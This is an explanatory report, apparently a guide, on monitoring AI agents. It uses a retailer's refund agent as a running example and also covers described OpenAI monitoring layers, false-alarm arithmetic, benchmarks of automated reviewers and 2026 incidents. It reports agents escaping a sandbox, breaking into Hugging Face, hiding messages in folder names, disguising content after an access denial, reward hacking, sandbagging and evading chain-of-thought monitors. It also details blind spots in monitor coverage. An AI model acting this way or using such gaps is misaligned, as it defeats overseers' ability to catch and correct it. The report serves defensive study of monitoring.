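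Scores from different methods aren't comparable, so a run with an outlier score of 10 isn't necessarily worse than one with a surprise of 6.9. Each method therefore needs its own threshold. The retailer also has to divide the 40 places among the methods, because five methods that each flagged 40 runs could produce up to 200 alerts.

The retailer should also combine alerts with the same cause. When a faulty template rejects 50 dishwasher claims, one alert with a count of 50 is easier to deal with than 50 separate ones, and it shows the scale of the problem immediately.

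For run 3117, the alert would contain the run number, the rule that fired, the two payments and a link to the trace. It would go to the payments manager, who must be told of grade 2 problems within four hours under the retailer's four-grade scale. She would check the order, find that the customer reported only one broken kettle and try to recover the second payment. If three such alerts arrived within an hour, she would switch off the refund tool until an engineer had looked at the timeouts. An alert that nobody has opened after an hour should go to someone else automatically.

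### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI monitors its own models with a much larger version of this process. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the system into four automated layers followed by a human response. The table is based on the accounts in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI.

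| Layer | What it receives | When it runs | What happens to flagged activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | As an initial screen, except on workloads that go straight to layer 1 | It goes to layer 1 |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | After layer 0; for workloads that skip it, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work | It goes to layer 2 |
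| 2: investigative agent | The agent's available history and the purpose of the task | When layer 1 flags something | It goes to layer 3, or to a person if the workload skips layer 3 |
| 3: automated investigation | The conversation, network logs, system records and past incidents | On sensitive workloads such as training, evaluations and internal coding | A security investigator decides whether to alert a person |
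| Human response | The alert and its evidence | When an investigator raises an alert | People examine the systems and contain the problem |

OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many problems as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. Later layers can dismiss a false alarm, but they can't catch a problem the probes missed unless it falls in the small random share of unflagged activity that OpenAI also sends on. If the probes catch 95% of problems, the reviewer catches 90% of those it receives, and the investigator confirms 90% of those the reviewer catches, the whole system catches 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. These percentages are invented because OpenAI did not publish detection rates in the post.

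Two kinds of work skip the layer 0 probes and go straight to the reviewer. One is frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding them for success at tasks. The other is OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag so much of this activity that screening it with them would save little. This work therefore gets closer scrutiny, because the more expensive reviewer examines it at every check.

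Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier version of the monitoring, from August, in which probes examined every token and passed concerns directly to automated investigators. That version covered reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimated that it added 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

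The layer 1 reviewer has the same context that the agent had when it acted, which makes it easier to tell whether an action was reasonable given what the agent knew. For the workloads that skip the probes, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes responding. A turn may last for hours, so OpenAI also runs the reviewer when the agent reaches the limit on how much text it can take in at once and replaces its earlier work with a summary. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for these workloads.

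If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the layer 2 investigator can read transcripts from before those summaries and reconstruct the sequence of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. A security investigator looks for events that require someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the closed environment where it is supposed to work). An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger, such as an agent misreporting its results.

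Layer 3 compares the transcript with records from outside it. If an agent wrote that it had only read a file, but the network log shows a large upload at the same time, the investigator has reason to call someone. The retailer's readers make the same kind of comparison when they check the payment ledger.

Human response is more limited than automated monitoring. When paging (an urgent notification to a person on duty) is on, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping paging on around the clock for every workload. Only frontier training can page someone at any hour; other workloads can do so only during working hours. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, so even a serious alert from an employee's coding session won't page anyone, although every turn is reviewed.

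Some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically. In August, OpenAI expected its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. By late October, it was working on software that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within that time. The software would help most when the person on duty is asleep or busy.

By then, OpenAI was monitoring every training run, evaluation and use of tools by models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

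OpenAI also runs a version for some outside customers, covering tool use by models that cross its critical threshold for cybersecurity. It covers tool requests made through the Responses API but not the older Chat Completions API. When the system flags a case, it can pause the conversation and ask the user to review it, or notify an enterprise customer's security team through a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. OpenAI's staff don't routinely examine flagged cases. If the retailer rented such a model, it would have to connect the webhook to its own alert queue and decide who responds.

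The retailer can build a small version of every layer except layer 0, which it can't reproduce. It could use fixed rules and outlier scores to select the runs that an automated reviewer reads in full. A second program could compare the flagged transcripts with the payment ledger and the mail server, and staff would receive only the cases that remained suspicious.

### Blocking, alerting and scanning afterwards

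How a score can be used depends on when it arrives. A blocking monitor holds an action until its check is complete. In run 3117, a gateway between the agent and the payment tool could have held the second refund while it looked for an identical one in the ledger. This would have delayed the customer by a second and saved the retailer $45. But every check adds a delay, and every false alarm stops legitimate work, so blocking is best suited to actions that are hard to undo and rules that are rarely wrong.

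Blocking also makes it harder to study an agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that blocking safeguards limit what the company can learn about how models would act without them. If the retailer's gateway rejects every refund above $200, the payment ledger will never show whether the agent would have overpaid. The retailer should log blocked attempts and count them separately.

When a monitor sends alerts during a run, the agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions. This prevents harm only if the agent is stopped in time. In the run with the leaked address, the agent changed the contact email at 10:03 and sent the invoice at 10:05. A monitor that scored the change within 30 seconds and automatically paused the agent would have prevented the leak. If the monitor had instead alerted a person who took ten minutes to respond, the invoice would already have been sent.

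Stopping an agent also takes time. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's Control Room system stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch. If the reviewer checked every 30 minutes and an alert took another 15 to reach someone, an agent that misbehaved just after a check could continue for about 45 minutes before a person learned of it, much longer than the 35 seconds Control Room might take to stop it.

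During training, OpenAI deliberately does not make the model wait for its monitors. When a monitor flags an example, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. If models received less reward whenever their reasoning revealed misconduct, they might learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop. The September guidelines do recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, but the automated graders that assign the rewards shouldn't have access to the reasoning, so that writing about an exploit doesn't itself reduce the reward.

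Scanning logs after a run ends is the slowest option, but it allows the most thorough analysis because the whole run is available and nobody is waiting. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents began this way, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the logs, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

A later scan can also use information that didn't exist when the agent acted. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond. At the retailer, a customer who replies "No, the other kettle" has pointed out an error that no rule covered. Scanning is also the natural way to find patterns across runs. Arora mentions slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination between agents that is visible only across the group. A monitor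 that examined one run at a time would miss a customer who gets one small undeserved refund every week.

The retailer needs all three. It could block duplicate refunds, raise an alert when an agent changes a contact address and then prepares to send personal details, and scan everything overnight for problems that no rule covers.

### How a monitor learns what is normal

Outlier scores, sequence models and clusters all need a baseline, a record of what the agent usually does. The retailer might build one from the previous 30 days of runs, with separate figures for each type of task. Staff should first read a sample of those runs, so that existing faults don't become part of the baseline.

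A new model can suddenly make the baseline useless. The monitor flags warranty disputes with 41 or more tool calls. If a new model checks every document twice and the median number of calls per dispute rises from 20 to 45, the monitor will flag more than half of all warranty disputes, and someone will soon notice the problem.

A more efficient model causes a problem that is harder to spot. Suppose the median falls to 8 calls and the MAD to 2. A run that gets stuck and takes 30 calls would score 7.4 against the new baseline, far above the cut-off of 3.5. But a monitor still using the old baseline scores it 1.7 and misses it. The monitor raises fewer alerts, and a manager may conclude that the new model makes fewer mistakes.

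A new prompt can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change. If the retailer tells the agent to check warehouse stock before every refund, a transition that used to be rare becomes routine. New products, a sales season or a change in the returns policy can also shift the figures. OpenAI has a similar difficulty with its internal monitoring, because changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models.

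Probes depend even more closely on the model. Their weights fit one model's activations, and the same activations may represent something else in its successor, so engineers have to retest the probes and usually retrain them. Automated reviewers transfer more easily because they read text, but a new model's text can differ too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A reviewer that worked well on the older model may therefore miss more on the newer one, even with the same prompt. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

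Before a new model deals with customers, the retailer can run it on several hundred past tasks. OpenAI does something similar with de-identified conversations, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. It can then compare models on the same tasks, but a model can detect from inconsistencies in the imitated responses that the setting is artificial, and behave differently. The retailer should therefore treat these runs as a provisional baseline. It could then give the new model 5% of real tasks for a week and calculate separate medians for it.

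Some parts of the baseline take longer to rebuild than others. A few hundred warranty disputes are enough for a reasonable median, but a transition with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in a thousand opportunities. Until the retailer has enough data, it should have its staff read more transcripts and rely more on fixed rules that apply to any model, such as the $200 limit.

A baseline that updates daily poses a different risk because it can adjust to gradual changes. Arora describes agents that gradually gain tools and access until they do far more than anyone approved. If the retailer's agent makes slightly more goodwill payments each week, a 30-day baseline will rise too, and no single day will look unusual. The retailer should keep the figures from the month it last approved the agent's permissions and compare each new month with those as well.

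## How accurately people and models judge transcripts

A monitor that scores every run misjudges some of them, and so do the people who check its alerts.

### False alarms and rare events

Suppose the agent leaks a customer's address in one run out of 10,000, or about once every two days. The retailer's monitor catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of sound runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it flags about 100 sound ones and, on average, 0.9 leaks. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

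precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

which here comes to 0.9%, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At five minutes per alert, staff would read for more than eight hours to find that one leak.

Better recall hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every leak, only 1% of its alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% (0.9 in 9,999), or one wrongly flagged run for every 11,000 sound ones.

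| False-alarm rate | False alerts in 10,000 runs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would still raise about ten false alerts a day, a third of the total. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection is limited by the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise attacks.

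The same monitor would have much higher precision for a more common fault. If 1% of runs contained a wrong refund, 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would make almost half the alerts real. The retailer should therefore calculate precision separately for each problem, because a single figure for the whole monitor would mostly reflect the common problems.

A second reviewer can filter out false alerts. If that reviewer confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, the combined recall falls to 81%, but about 45% of the remaining alerts are real. This works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both use the same model and the same ambiguous policy, the second may confirm most of the false alerts.

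False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a search for misbehaviour in 8,600 transcripts of real use. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 86 false findings there, and without further checks, a behaviour that never occurred would appear to occur in 1% of runs.

### Automated reviewers against expert labels

Researchers measure a reviewer's accuracy by giving it transcripts that experts have already labelled. *TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025) tests whether models can find the errors in transcripts. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tests whether they can tell if web agents succeeded at tasks such as shopping and filling in forms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *MALT* (2025), a dataset that covers two kinds of misconduct. In reward hacking, an agent meets the scoring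 criteria without doing what the task's designers intended. In sandbagging, it deliberately performs below its ability.

| Test | Transcripts | Who labelled them | What the model had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148, from research and coding tasks | Four annotators with software experience | Name the type and location of each error | 18% joint accuracy on research tasks, 5% on coding (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
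| Lù and colleagues | 1,302, from web tasks | Six experts on web agents | Decide whether the agent succeeded | 70% precision, 83% recall (GPT-4o) |
| METR | 2,690 reviewed by people, out of 10,919 | Contractors and METR staff | Score each run from 0 to 10 for misconduct | 87% recall for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging, at a 5% false-alarm rate |

The *TRAIL* scores are low partly because a model gets no credit under joint accuracy for finding the right step if it mislabels the error. On location alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% on research tasks and 24% on coding tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20% for location on the research tasks, yet its overall ratings of those runs had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.74. A model can apparently recognise a bad run without finding the step where it went wrong.

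The transcripts were also very long. The coding transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Scores tended to fall as transcripts got longer. The record of a kettle refund is far shorter, so the retailer can expect better results from the same models.

The precision figure from Lù and colleagues means that about 30% of the runs GPT-4o judged successful had actually failed. Most of the retailer's runs succeed, so a much smaller share of its approved runs would be failures, but the reviewer could still miss a large share of the failures that occur. No model was best on all five sets of web tasks, so the retailer should test several on its own transcripts.

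The experts also marked whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could cause harm, such as buying products nobody had asked for. This is close to what the retailer worries about, and GPT-4o mini judged it poorly. Working from a text description of the final web page, it caught 71% of these side effects, but its precision was 7%, so it flagged about 13 harmless runs for every side effect it caught. Adding a screenshot lowered the share it caught to 32%.

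METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because its staff could review about that many false alerts during an evaluation. At the retailer, 5% would mean almost 250 false alerts a day, six times what its staff can check. Because the dataset has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, chance alone could also move the 87% figure by about six percentage points in either direction.

None of these tests could show that a monitor has a false-alarm rate low enough to find rare leaks. METR had 1,014 runs that people had confirmed as harmless. By the rule of three, a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Establishing a rate below 0.009% takes about 33,000 sound runs without a false alarm, which is almost a week of the retailer's traffic. The retailer can measure this rate, but not recall, from its own alerts. Because nearly all its runs are sound, it can divide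 the number of false alerts by the number of runs.

### Recall that isn't real

A reviewer can also achieve high recall by flagging many runs regardless of what is in them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk to test for this. He took correct runs, inserted a fault into a single step and compared the reviewer's verdicts on the faulty and original versions. The measure he used, paired discrimination, is

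D = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their original versions flagged)

Four of the fault types changed something during the run but left the agent's final reply unchanged. At the retailer, this would be an agent that refunds the wrong order and then sends the usual polite confirmation. A reviewer that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault type. It couldn't have detected the faults, because it received the same text for the original runs. It flagged those just as often, so D was zero.

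Mohammadi then told the same model to check every step. It flagged all the faults of those four types and none of 100 sound runs. The model was small, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so giving the reviewer the right evidence can matter more than its size. However, the transcripts came from a scripted agent, and each faulty run had one planted fault, so they were tidier than real ones. With only 100 sound runs tested, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6%, or almost 180 false alerts a day at the retailer.

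High agreement can be just as misleading. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with an automated reviewer on 1,917 transcripts. Both assessed whether the agent's tool outputs supported its answer, and they agreed 77.6% of the time. But both rejected most answers, so chance would have produced about 75% agreement, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. A vendor that advertises a monitor's accuracy should therefore also give its recall and false-alarm rate.

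### Explicit and implicit signs

Automated reviewers do best when the transcript contains an explicit sign of the problem. A refusal, for example, is usually visible in what the agent writes, even if the wording varies. Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal classifier on 400 transcripts. It had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1, and it chose the right category out of four 99% of the time. A single researcher supplied the reference labels, so the scores measure how well the classifier matched that person's judgement.

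Reward hacking often leaves a visible trace as well. In METR's tests, hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor barely changed how often it caught reward hacking, probably because the cheat was in the code the agent wrote. Only a few of those runs had visible reasoning, so the comparison is weak. For sandbagging, hiding the reasoning clearly reduced the monitor's accuracy. An agent that holds back may give an ordinary wrong answer, which doesn't show that the agent could have done better.

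This is a problem for a retailer that rents a closed model and receives only summaries of its reasoning. The payment tool's records show when the agent issues a refund twice, but if the agent could have found a replacement dishwasher and stopped looking after one search, the transcript looks like that of an agent that tried and failed. METR warns that monitors may never detect some sandbagging from a single transcript, and suggests comparing an agent's performance across tasks.

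METR's sandbagging results also depend on artificial examples. METR found no severe natural cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model edit the reasoning to remove mentions of those instructions. In many of the resulting transcripts, the sandbagging was obvious because the agent wrote that it wanted to sabotage the task, so the 78% recall is probably higher than a monitor would achieve on subtler cases.

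*TRAIL* shows a similar gap for ordinary errors. Most models identified some false statements in the agent's text, but almost all scored zero on context handling failures, in which the agent loses track of an instruction or earlier information. To spot such a failure, a reviewer has to remember what the agent should have known and notice that it is missing.

People also have trouble with implicit signs. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers checked generated transcripts of coding agents, some meant to contain reward hacking, and accepted about 81% as realistic examples. They rejected more in categories that required subjective judgement, such as whether an agent had made its code seem more complex than it was. This suggests that even specialists disagree with the intended label more often when the evidence is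 ambiguous, although the rejections don't measure how many hacks the engineers would miss.

A monitor can miss even an explicit sign of misbehavior. METR describes an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster. The agent instead altered the clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster, and explained the trick in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, and its output included a statement that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

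### What newer models have changed

Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so the 2025 scores probably understate what the best reviewers can do now. The older tests also suggest that better models help. In METR's tests, GPT-5 was the best monitor, and the top AUROC for reward hacking was 0.96, while o4-mini's was between 0.79 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. METR used the same prompt for every model and suspects that this disadvantaged the Claude models. In *TRAIL*, OpenAI's o3 scored 54% for locating errors in research transcripts when it reasoned at length and 33% when it reasoned briefly.

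Changes since then are harder to measure because newer tests use different transcripts and labels. *RH-Detect* (2026) tries to fix this for reward hacking by converting eleven public datasets, with 92,761 entries in total, to a common format. Each dataset had its own labels and evaluation procedure, so a monitor's scores on different datasets were hard to compare. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) improves the labels by having more than one expert judge its 931 runs of phone agents, whereas most runs in *AgentRewardBench* had only one.

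Long transcripts remain a problem. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks models to judge every step an agent takes while operating a computer, and there are sometimes hundreds. Several models, including some from the Claude and Gemini families, returned errors because the transcripts had too many images or too much data. The retailer's transcripts are mostly text, but customers attach photographs to warranty claims, so the retailer should check that its reviewer receives all of them.

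Even with newer models, people still need to check the labels. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts with reward hacking by research agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the cheats planted in 128 of them, and people also audited the collection. The other 41 contained natural cheating, which was hard to find because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. Planting faults makes it easy to know the right answer, but a monitor that finds planted faults may miss natural ones.

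### How attention fails

Much of what psychologists know about human monitoring comes from tasks simpler than reading a transcript. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes volunteers who watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key at each occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

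Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had only a moment to notice a double jump, transcript readers can stop, go back and compare the closing message with the payment ledger. Their work is also more varied. But each of the retailer's readers spends two and a half hours on mostly sound transcripts, and their attention could fade over that time too. A break every half hour takes little time, and the random order of the transcripts means that the same kinds of run don't always come last.

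People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to transcripts, because transcript readers follow a procedure and searching a luggage image takes only seconds. But the tendency to give up early could easily carry over. A reader who has opened 200 transcripts without finding a leaked address may stop comparing email addresses carefully. Including riskier runs in the sample also helps here, because readers then find problems more often.

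This effect could be worse for people who check alerts. If only 1% of alerts are real, they face the same odds as people in the harder version of the luggage test. If they also dismissed 30% of real alerts, a monitor with 90% recall would lead to action on only 63% of leaks. False alarms can therefore make a company miss problems its software has already found.

Automated advice can also make people less careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gave volunteers a simulated flying task that required watching several instruments. Some volunteers had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they were more likely to miss it than those without an aid. They also followed some wrong recommendations that reliable instruments contradicted.

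This result probably applies to anyone who reads a monitor's verdict before the transcript. The volunteers were not trained professionals, and a reader has more time than a pilot, but an alert with a fluent explanation is easy to accept. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding a monitor's output from the people who label the transcripts used to test it. The retailer can do this for its daily sample, but not fully for alerts, because the reader knows from the alert that something may be wrong. For alerts, the retailer could show her the cited lines first, and the monitor's explanation only after she has written down her own view.

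Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, but burnout has many causes, and this figure doesn't measure how many alerts staff missed because of it. The comparison with monitoring agents is still reasonable, because both jobs involve sorting through many false alerts. Agent alerts may take even longer to check. In one of their examples, a bank's agent may have broken a rule while signing up a client, and a reviewer needs to know the field to tell whether its decision was defensible or discriminatory.

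### How well people read agent logs

There is little direct evidence on how well people read agent transcripts, and most of it comes from researchers who were building tests for models. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's runs on one set of tasks. The two experts knew the tasks well and had software designed for the purpose, but they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in only 89.3% of runs.

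Deshpande and colleagues had researchers check their annotators' work in four rounds. The checkers changed the labels on 5.6% of the steps in the coding transcripts they examined. Only about 19% of the steps in the coding transcripts contained an error, so if most of the changes concerned those steps, the annotators had missed or mislabelled a substantial share of the errors. The checkers most often changed the label for wasteful repetition of tool calls.

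These annotators worked under much better conditions than the retailer's readers. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each transcript, and four rounds of checking added 20 minutes each, for a total of about two hours per transcript. None of these figures measures how many faults someone misses when reading their thirtieth transcript of the morning at five minutes per transcript. The assumption that the retailer's readers notice 70% of problems is therefore a guess, and the retailer should replace it with its own measurements.

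Careful reading finds problems that searches miss. METR's dataset includes 8,229 runs in which its searches found no misconduct but which nobody read closely. Based on the runs that people did review, METR estimates that about 6% of these, or almost 500 runs, contain misconduct that the searches missed. Its staff also found, by other means, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that the monitors had failed to flag.

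### The mistakes each tends to make

A human reviewer's mistakes vary with attention, knowledge and time of day. A tired reader may skim the middle of a transcript and miss a second refund that they might catch the next morning. An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but a flaw in its criteria affects every run to which they apply. For example, if its prompt still contains an outdated 14-day returns period, it will approve every refusal that the agent bases on the same rule.

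Models can also apply criteria too literally. If the retailer tells its reviewer to flag any message that contains a home address, it might receive an alert for every ordinary delivery confirmation. Fixed rules are even more literal. In a web task described by Lù and colleagues, the official check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected an agent that named the right park in a full sentence. Such rules recognised 56% of the successful runs, although when they marked a run as successful, they were right more often than any model.

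Reviewers sometimes overlook one word of the task. One customer asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped without buying it, but the automated reviewer reported a successful purchase. Reviewers also tend to believe an agent's own account of its work. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists further errors models make when comparing two transcripts, including preferring the longer one and failing to notice that a tool call contains the wrong values. At the retailer, the second error could hide a $450 refund on a $45 kettle.

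In a long transcript, a reviewer may lose track of information in the middle. One remedy is to divide the transcript into parts, as METR did, repeating the first five messages in each part so that the monitor always had the task description. This could still fail in the run with the leaked address if the change of email falls in one part and the invoice in the next, because neither part would contain the whole problem. Wang and colleagues describe other designs, including one that first extracts the relevant passages and then judges them together. That design could catch the problem, as long as the extraction doesn't discard the email change as routine.

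METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, even though the scale allowed them, which can make it hard to choose which runs to check. Suppose the retailer's reviewer gives 3% of runs, or 150 a day, a 10 and nearly all the others a 0. The retailer's staff can check only 0.8% of runs, but no threshold will select the worst 0.8%, because all 150 have the same score. The retailer would have to choose among them at random or rank them by something else, such as refund size.

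Dubois and colleagues also found that their automated reviewer sometimes started doing the agent's task instead of judging it, which a person is unlikely to do by mistake. They warn that reviewers may report content that isn't in the transcript. Rerunning the same model can reveal errors that vary between runs, but not a misunderstanding it repeats every time.

Combining different methods is more promising. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared a monitor with a simple check for suspiciously high scores on one set of runs. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. Both raised so many false alarms that people had to review everything the methods flagged.

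A model's errors are consistent, which makes them easier to correct than a person's. If a reader discovers that the monitor has been using the old returns period, an engineer can correct the prompt and rescan every stored transcript overnight. But when a tired reader overlooks a refund, someone has to reread that transcript to find it.

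## What monitoring caught and missed in practice

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, reached the internet from closed environments and, in one case, sent a false tip to the police. The companies published many of the dates and volumes, so outsiders can estimate how long each event went unnoticed and whether reviewing a daily sample would have revealed it.

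Some of these events went unnoticed because no person or monitor was checking the logs. In others, a person or a monitor checked the evidence but misclassified it. Extending a monitor to more runs fixes only the first problem. Almost all the figures come from the companies, and some describe tests they ran after the event.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

The monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents had the fullest logs of any system described here. It received the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, and by March it reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending. In tens of millions of runs, no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently schemes against its users.

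IT Brief UK describes an agent that responded to an "Access is denied" error by trying to disguise suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked bad. It then switched to a method that obeyed the rules. Someone who read only the end of the transcript would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI traced the behaviour to the wording of its own prompt. Changing that wording made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

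OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and a monitor is likely to flag the same obvious cases. If there were 30 reports, the monitor could still be missing up to 10% of such cases, by the rule of three. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in real traffic.

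A daily sample would have found very little here. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one run in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. Reviewers who read 50 random transcripts a day for five months would read 7,500 in total and have about a 31% chance of seeing at least one flagged run. Their chance of seeing a real case would be lower, because many of the flagged runs were OpenAI's deliberate tests.

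In March, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing the version of the system in use until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor didn't check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work into a summary, so it could miss whatever the agent had done before them.

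They also found that the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. Two settings controlled by the user's software could also switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these problems and is still working on one. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, then corrected this on 29 October. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary. METR and Redwood did not test the later changes.

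The two coverage figures are for different months, so both may be correct. But the 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local setups that the monitor never reached, while the 10% was traffic that OpenAI thought the monitor was reading. The retailer could make the same mistake if it counted every run sent to its monitor as reviewed, so it should also record which lines of each transcript the monitor received. A daily sample would quickly expose a 10% gap, because 50 random transcripts would have a 99% chance of including at least one affected run, but the readers would have to check what the monitor had received as well as what the agent had done.

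### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well they can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. Some escaped through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and went looking for the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers.

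OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations. It had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding agents, not research work. Ordinary security tools still monitored the network and user accounts, and they raised several alerts. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), with times in UTC.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
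|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand the significance of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
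| 5 July | OpenAI's systems raised an alert after heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the server and let evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

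Apart from the missing monitors, the responders made an error of judgement on 27 June. They had identified the right evaluation and knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They may have found this less alarming because the evaluation was a hacking test, in which attacks are expected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

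On 5 July, the responders fixed the server but not the agents' behaviour. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July an agent had reached the internet again. The agents also created a new message board by writing messages in folder names. A rule that searched for the old message files would have missed it.

### How OpenAI learned of the attack

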